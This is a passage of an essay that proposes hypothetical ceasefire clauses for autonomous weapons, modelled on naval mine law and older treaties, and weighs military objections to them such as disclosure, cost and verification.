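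In the Paris agreement of January 1973, the United States promised to "remove, permanently deactivate or destroy" the mines it had dropped in North Vietnamese waters. The Navy had put timers on the first mines, in May 1972, so that they would arm only after 72 hours and foreign ships could leave port. By the time American crews came to sweep the mines, timers had already shut down or destroyed so many that the sweep set off only one.

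No ceasefire rule of this kind exists yet for autonomous weapons. The clauses below are inferred from mine law and older treaties, and applied to a hypothetical ceasefire that two governments sign on 20 March.

| Clause | Model | How it might apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side names the areas where a weapon it cannot reach may still attack | Danger zones in the 1907 convention | "The strait, within these coordinates" |
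| Each type of weapon has its own stop date | Grace periods in the Treaty of Ghent | Drones on 20 March, submersibles on 23 March, mines on 30 April |
| Neither side renews any weapon's authority after signing | Expiry timers | Headquarters sends its last renewal before noon |
| A neutral party holds the exact positions | Mine records, which also go to the UN Secretary-General | The mediator opens the file if a ship sinks or the truce becomes permanent |
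| An attack inside a declared area and period leads to compensation | Return of prizes under the Treaty of Ghent | The owner pays for the submarine, and the truce continues |

The last clause would help most in the first hours after an attack. If a mine sank a submarine in the strait on 25 March, the victim could check the declared area and date instead of judging whether the attacker's explanation was honest. An attack outside the declared limits would count as a breach, even if the attacker said it had lost contact with the weapon.

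A side could abuse the first clause by declaring a huge area of sea dangerous to keep up a blockade. The text would therefore need to cap the area or make that side responsible for guiding ships through it. The dates would also not be guarantees. If a navy had laid 1,000 mines that only just met the protocol's 120-day standard, one could still be live after 120 days.

### The military case against such duties

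Commanders want autonomous weapons most where communications are worst. Deveraux notes that the American limit on time and area already puts an extra burden on units in those places. A stricter duty would add to that burden. A receiver adds cost and gives the enemy something to attack, which is partly why the Pentagon never fielded the LOCAAS.

If the expiry date is public, an attacker also knows how long to wait. A defender whose mines stop working after 30 days has to keep laying new ones, perhaps under fire, while older types would have kept working for years. This is a serious objection for a small country next to a large one.

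Deveraux argues more generally that most restrictions should depend on the operation. A limit of three days without contact may be reckless near a busy port and overcautious in an empty stretch of ocean, so a treaty with a single number would be wrong for one of them. This is a good argument against a universal time limit, but not against requiring each commander to choose a limit and write it down, as his own checklist would.

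Disclosing a list of dangerous areas also shows the enemy where it can sail safely, and a government can't take the list back if the truce collapses. The government gives away less if the list includes only areas and dates, and armies have accepted a similar loss by agreeing to hand over their mine records. But those records mostly help people clear ground that an army has already left, while a navy may want to use the strait again.

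Cheating is harder to prevent because nobody can see from the outside whether a submersible has a timer or how long it is set for, so each side would have to trust the other. An army can test land mines by laying a few thousand and counting how many fail, and it could let foreign observers watch. A navy could demonstrate a submersible's timer the same way, but could load different software the next day.
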